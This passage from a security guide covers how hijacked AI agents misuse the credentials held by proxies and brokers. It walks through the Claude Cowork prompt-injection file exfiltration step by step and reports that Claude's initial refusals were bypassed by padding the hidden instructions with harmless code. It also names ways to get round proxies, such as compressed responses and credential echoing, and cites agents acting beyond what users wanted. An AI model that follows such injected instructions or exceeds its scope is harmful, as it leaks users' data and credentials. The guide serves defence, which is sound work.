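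## What an attacker can do without obtaining the credential

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use the company's authority without stealing the agent's token. Making the token work only from the agent's container renders it useless if stolen, but doesn't prevent this misuse, because the hijacked agent is already in that container.

### Hardy's compiler

This kind of attack is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler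 had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

The customer never obtained permission to change the billing file. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, which installed it. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using for a particular write. Having the compiler check file names would not have solved this, because some customers could have good reasons to write to the billing file's directory, and the compiler's programmers couldn't know which files there would later be sensitive. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

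Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it, so can't give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

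An egress proxy is in the same position as the compiler. It holds a GitHub token from the company and receives requests from the agent. It authenticates any request that comes from the right sandbox and goes to an allowed host.

The agent is also a confused deputy, and it is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote a customer's output. A language model receives the developer's task and the attacker's issue as one text, so it can't reliably tell who made each request. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. These help if someone other than the model chooses them. If the developer starts a session with access to one branch of one repository, an injected agent can't reach other branches or repositories, but it can still do harm on that branch.

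In the running example, the attacker can misuse the GitHub token through the agent from minute 30 to minute 120, within the token's scope. At one request per second, that is 5,400 requests. The effects can outlast the session. Malicious code the agent pushed stays in the repository until somebody finds it, and if the token has administrator rights, the attacker could have the agent add a new key to use later.

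### The Claude Cowork incident

An attacker may not need the company's credential. Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine that can contact only the domains on an allowlist, which has to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork doesn't work without Anthropic's API.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use that domain to take a user's files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes these steps:

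1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential real estate files.
2. The user adds a Word document from the internet that poses as a skill. It contains hidden instructions in white one-point text, along with an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the skill, and Claude reads the instructions.
4. Claude runs a command that uploads the largest file to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's key.
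5. The proxy finds api.anthropic.com on the allowlist and passes the request. The file arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this. The uploaded file, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model. The same method also worked in a separate test on Opus 4.5, a more resistant model, which uploaded customer records after reading a malicious integration guide.

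The researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the flaw in October 2025 in the feature of Claude's chat product that runs code, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes. In his version of the attack, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes per upload. Claude often refused at first, apparently because an API key in a document looked suspicious, but it complied once the instructions included plenty of harmless code. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. Five days later it said this had been a mistake, but the flaw was still there when Cowork launched.

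Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but this made no difference because the attacker supplied a credential. The proxy worked as intended, checking only the destination.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with the session-token check described earlier. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and rejects any request that carries a key other than the session's token. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But hostile code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy. Rehberger had suggested the same restriction in October, recommending that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A proxy that always overwrites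 the login header would also have helped, because the file would have gone to the user's own account.

Anthropic concludes that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain gives a hijacked agent every function that the domain offers:

| What the operator allows | What a hijacked agent might also do there |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, to run the model | Upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account |
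| GitHub, to fetch and push code | Publish data in an issue or a public repository |
| A cloud storage service, to download packages | Upload data to storage that the attacker rents |
| OneDrive, to open documents | Create a download link that works without a login |

The last row comes from a Microsoft case that Willison discussed in May 2026. An injected agent could leak a link that lets the attacker download a file without any of the user's credentials.

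Before allowing a domain, an operator should therefore find out whether strangers can have accounts there, and whether the proxy can restrict traffic to the company's own account. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* said that Claude Code's sandbox ensures that even a successful injection is "fully isolated". The Cowork incident shows why that claim is too strong for any sandbox that can contact a service open to the public.

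### When a service sends the credential back

An agent can sometimes turn misuse of a credential into theft. A proxy can ensure that only GitHub receives the GitHub token, but it can't control what GitHub does with it. If the service includes the token in its response, the agent can read it. This can happen in several ways:

- **Error messages.** A service rejects a request and quotes the value it didn't accept.
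- **Echo functions.** A debugging page returns the headers of the request it received.
- **Stored content.** Some proxies replace the placeholder anywhere in a request. An agent can then put the placeholder in an ordinary text field, such as a customer's name. The service saves the real credential as the name, and the agent reads it back.

The third way is worse if the text is public, because the attacker can read it on the service's website without going through the proxy.

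Well-documented thefts of a proxied credential by this route are hard to find, and Varlock's *Credential proxy* says that real APIs rarely return credentials. But programs do sometimes expose credentials by mistake. In May 2026, Composer, a package installer for the programming language PHP, began printing entire GitHub tokens in an error message because its format check rejected a new token format, apparently the longer one GitHub had begun introducing in April. Packagist's *Composer 2.9.8 and 2.2.28 fix GitHub Actions token disclosure in error messages* (2026) advised affected organisations to switch off their automated builds until they had updated. Composer runs on the user's side, so behind a proxy it would have printed only a placeholder, but a remote service with the same bug would return the real token.

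The 16 probes by Kenney and colleagues didn't test a permitted service that returns the credential, or one that an attacker has taken over.

Varlock's proxy, like Daytona's, replaces the real credential in a response with the placeholder, but it searches only uncompressed text of up to 2 megabytes. An injected agent inside the sandbox can ask the service to compress its responses so that the proxy won't search them. The proxy also looks only for exact matches, so it misses a credential that the service has shortened or encoded.

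Limiting where the credential can go is safer. fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a proxy that inserts a secret only if the domain, method, path and header all match a rule. An agent can't use such a proxy to save the token as a customer's name, and the operator can leave any page known to echo requests out of the rules. A short lifetime limits the damage if a service returns the credential anyway.

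### Narrower scopes

These leaks are probably rare, whereas a hijacked agent can attempt ordinary misuse in every session. Kenney and colleagues' threat scores, which are expert judgement, reflect this. Moving the credential behind a boundary reduced the scores for finding it in the sandbox and for sending it to the wrong host from 20 to 4 each. The highest remaining scores were for over-privileged connections, which fell from 20 to 15, and indirect injection, which fell from 25 to 12. Kenney and colleagues suggest running an established injection benchmark against an agent whose credentials are behind such a boundary, which would measure the risk instead of relying on judgement.

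The most direct remedy is to give the credential fewer permissions, and many credentials have far too many. Hush Security searched about 82,000 public files that configure coding agents' tool connections, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026). Of the exposed credentials whose scope it could classify, 53% gave access to an entire organisation, account, workspace or database. Of all the credentials written directly into the files, 24% were of types designed to be both broad and permanent. People who publish their keys may also be careless about permissions, so these percentages could be lower across all agents.

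Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and logins for individual users instead of a shared administrator token. The company in the running example could give the proxy one GitHub token that only reads code and another that can push it. The agent needs the second token once or twice in two hours, so the proxy could keep it switched off the rest of the time. Anthropic similarly says that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production.

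Permissions can also shrink each time one agent passes work to another, as in the Accenture design for booking a trip. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) works similarly. When someone revokes a token, the broker also revokes the tokens derived from it.

### Rules for individual requests

When a service issues only full-access keys, rules on a request's method and path can still limit misuse, as in the Vercel and Cloudflare proxies described earlier. Vercel also lets operators forward matching requests to their own server for checks that its rules can't express. It attaches a signed token to each forwarded request so the server can identify the sandbox that sent it.

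Writing good rules requires knowing how the service works. In the running example, suppose a rule should let the agent read from GitHub but not write to it. POST requests usually create or change something, but Git uses them to fetch code as well as to push it, so blocking them all would also stop the agent from fetching code. The rule has to use the path instead, which ends in `git-upload-pack` for a fetch and `git-receive-pack` for a push.

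The broker that Jin and colleagues built first checks that the operator has permitted a request's host, method and path. It then limits the size, refuses any login header the agent supplied, and checks that the body has the permitted structure. Checking the body could handle GitHub's GraphQL interface, where rules on the path don't help, but somebody has to describe the permitted structure for each kind of request. For SSH, the broker fixes the remote machine, the user and the beginning of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the size of the output.

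A gateway for tool servers can apply rules to whole tools. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes a free one from Tuskira that checks each call against a profile, a list of tools that the agent may use. This gateway hides forbidden tools from the agent and also refuses calls to them, while some systems only hide them. An attacker therefore gains nothing by telling the agent the name of a hidden tool. The operator has to tie each agent's gateway key to a profile. Otherwise an injected agent can name any profile in its request, including the one with the most permissions.

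Limits on quantity help when each request is permitted on its own. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, restricts the number of requests, their size and their destination. In the earlier example of a shop whose agent can refund up to 50 euros without approval, an attacker could take 900 euros in 18 refunds. A daily limit of 200 euros across all refunds would stop the attack after the fourth one.

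None of these rules can detect whether an attacker caused a request, since a 40-euro refund to an attacker may have exactly the same form as one to a real customer.

### The Git proxy in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web, which runs coding sessions on Anthropic's servers, combines several of these limits. According to Anthropic, the sandbox holds no GitHub token. Git inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a separate, narrowly scoped credential. The proxy checks this credential and then the Git operation, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session. It adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub only after these checks pass.

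If the company in the running example used such a proxy, the injected agent couldn't overwrite the main branch or push to another repository, even if the GitHub token allowed both. It could still push malicious code to the session's branch. That code would do little harm while it waited for review, unless the company's build system automatically runs code from new branches. In that case the code could read any credentials the build system gives it, which would be a new leak outside the sandbox.

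An attacker can also use the branch to leak data, because the example's project is public and anyone can read what the agent pushes. An injected agent could call `get_order` for customers' records, save them in a file and push the file to the permitted branch, and every check would pass. The company could prevent this by having the agent push to a private copy of the repository and having a developer read the changes before publishing them.

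### Human approval

A person can notice that a commit contains customers' records, which a rule about branches wouldn't catch. But people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful user would also approve most of them, because most commands are harmless, but Anthropic also reports that within weeks users paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Experienced users let Claude act without asking roughly twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted it more.

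One response is to ask the user for approval less often. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands confined to the sandbox don't need approval. Another is to have a second model approve routine actions. Claude Code's auto mode does this and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes further than the user wanted. Prompt injection didn't cause those actions, so the 17% figure doesn't measure how many injected actions auto mode would miss.

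Kenney and colleagues would save human approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo:

- transfers of money
- deletion
- publishing outside the company
- changes to permissions
- bulk exports
- changes to production systems
- expensive requests

A developer who sees two approval prompts in a session can read both. The prompt should come from the proxy or tool server and show the actual request, because an injected agent could describe a malicious push as a small bug fix. Approval is also weak against attacks that deceive the user, as in Anthropic's phishing test, because someone who has just pasted the attacker's instructions will probably approve the resulting requests.

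The table applies these controls to the GitHub token in the running example. The attacker has the same 90 minutes in every row.

| What the proxy permits | What the attacker can do through the agent |
|---|---|
| Any request, with a token for all the developer's repositories | Read or change all of them |
| Any request, with a token for one public repository | Change its unprotected branches and publish data in its issues |
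| Fetching code and pushing to the session's branch | Put malicious code or customers' records on that branch |
| Fetching code, with a person approving each push | Get something onto the branch only if the person misses it |

### Breaking into the broker

An attacker can also ignore the agent and go after the proxy, vault or tool server that holds many agents' credentials.

An early case occurred in 2024 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Users can run applications there, called Spaces, and store the credentials that the applications need. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported unauthorised access to the platform and a suspicion that the intruder had read some of these credentials. The company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them and advised users to replace any other key or token and switch to tokens with narrower permissions.

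In 2026, attackers broke into several services that hold credentials for agents and other software. The best-documented case is Composio, which stores users' connections to services such as GitHub and Gmail so that agents can use them. According to Composio (2026), an attacker first gained access to an internal AI tool that monitored its systems, then used it to reach the software that repairs broken connections. The attacker then added malicious tools and eventually ran their own code where Composio runs its customers' tools. The break-in therefore depended partly on misusing an agent with broad access.

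The attacker obtained 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 others. Composio says these were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 keys that customers used to log in to Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach also affected the GitHub tokens of some users of Hyperagent, a product that relied on Composio for its connections.

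Composio could cancel most OAuth connections itself, but users had to get replacements for most stored API keys from the services that issued them. Composio contacted more than 50 of those services for help. It also deleted every Composio key created before late on 22 May, so customers who hadn't replaced theirs lost service.

Other attackers reached stored credentials in different ways:

- **Braintrust**, which evaluates AI systems, discovered in May that hackers had entered one of its AWS accounts and compromised stored keys for AI providers, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.
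- **Klue**, a business software company, lost customers' access and refresh tokens for Salesforce in June. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that held them.
- **OpenCode** runs a service called Console that holds a team's AI keys and adds them to requests, much like the proxies described earlier. In October, an intruder entered an old system that OpenCode was about to retire. The breach affected 1.4% of Console's users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026).
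- **Mittwald**, a German web host, offered an MCP server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their websites. An attacker used a flaw in it to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 projects, according to David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*.

Attackers also move quickly when someone publishes a flaw in a gateway. In April 2026 the developers of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that holds keys for AI providers, disclosed a bug in the code that checks callers' keys. Anyone who could connect to the gateway could use the bug to read its database without logging in. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (2026) reports that attacks began 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's public database. The attackers went directly to the three tables that held keys and settings. Sysdig, the security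 company that observed the attacks, did not confirm that they had compromised anyone.

These breaches are a reason to choose a broker carefully, but not to put the credentials back in the sandbox, where a single successful injection can leak them. A small proxy that accepts connections only from one company's sandboxes is a less attractive target than a public service with more than a million connections. But the company has to update the proxy promptly, and one it wrote itself may have more flaws than a widely used one. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up, while the proxy it built for Cowork's allowlist failed.

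A company can also make the credentials in the broker less useful to a thief. Some services accept a credential only from certain network addresses, so a copy doesn't work from the attacker's computer. Composio added this restriction to its own keys after the breach, though valid keys then stopped working for customers whose addresses changed. Composio also stopped returning stored access tokens through its API, since a broker has little reason to return them if it makes the requests itself. Expiring tokens don't help if the broker stores the refresh tokens beside them, as Klue's did. The company should record in advance who can revoke each remaining credential and how, because the broker may not be able to.
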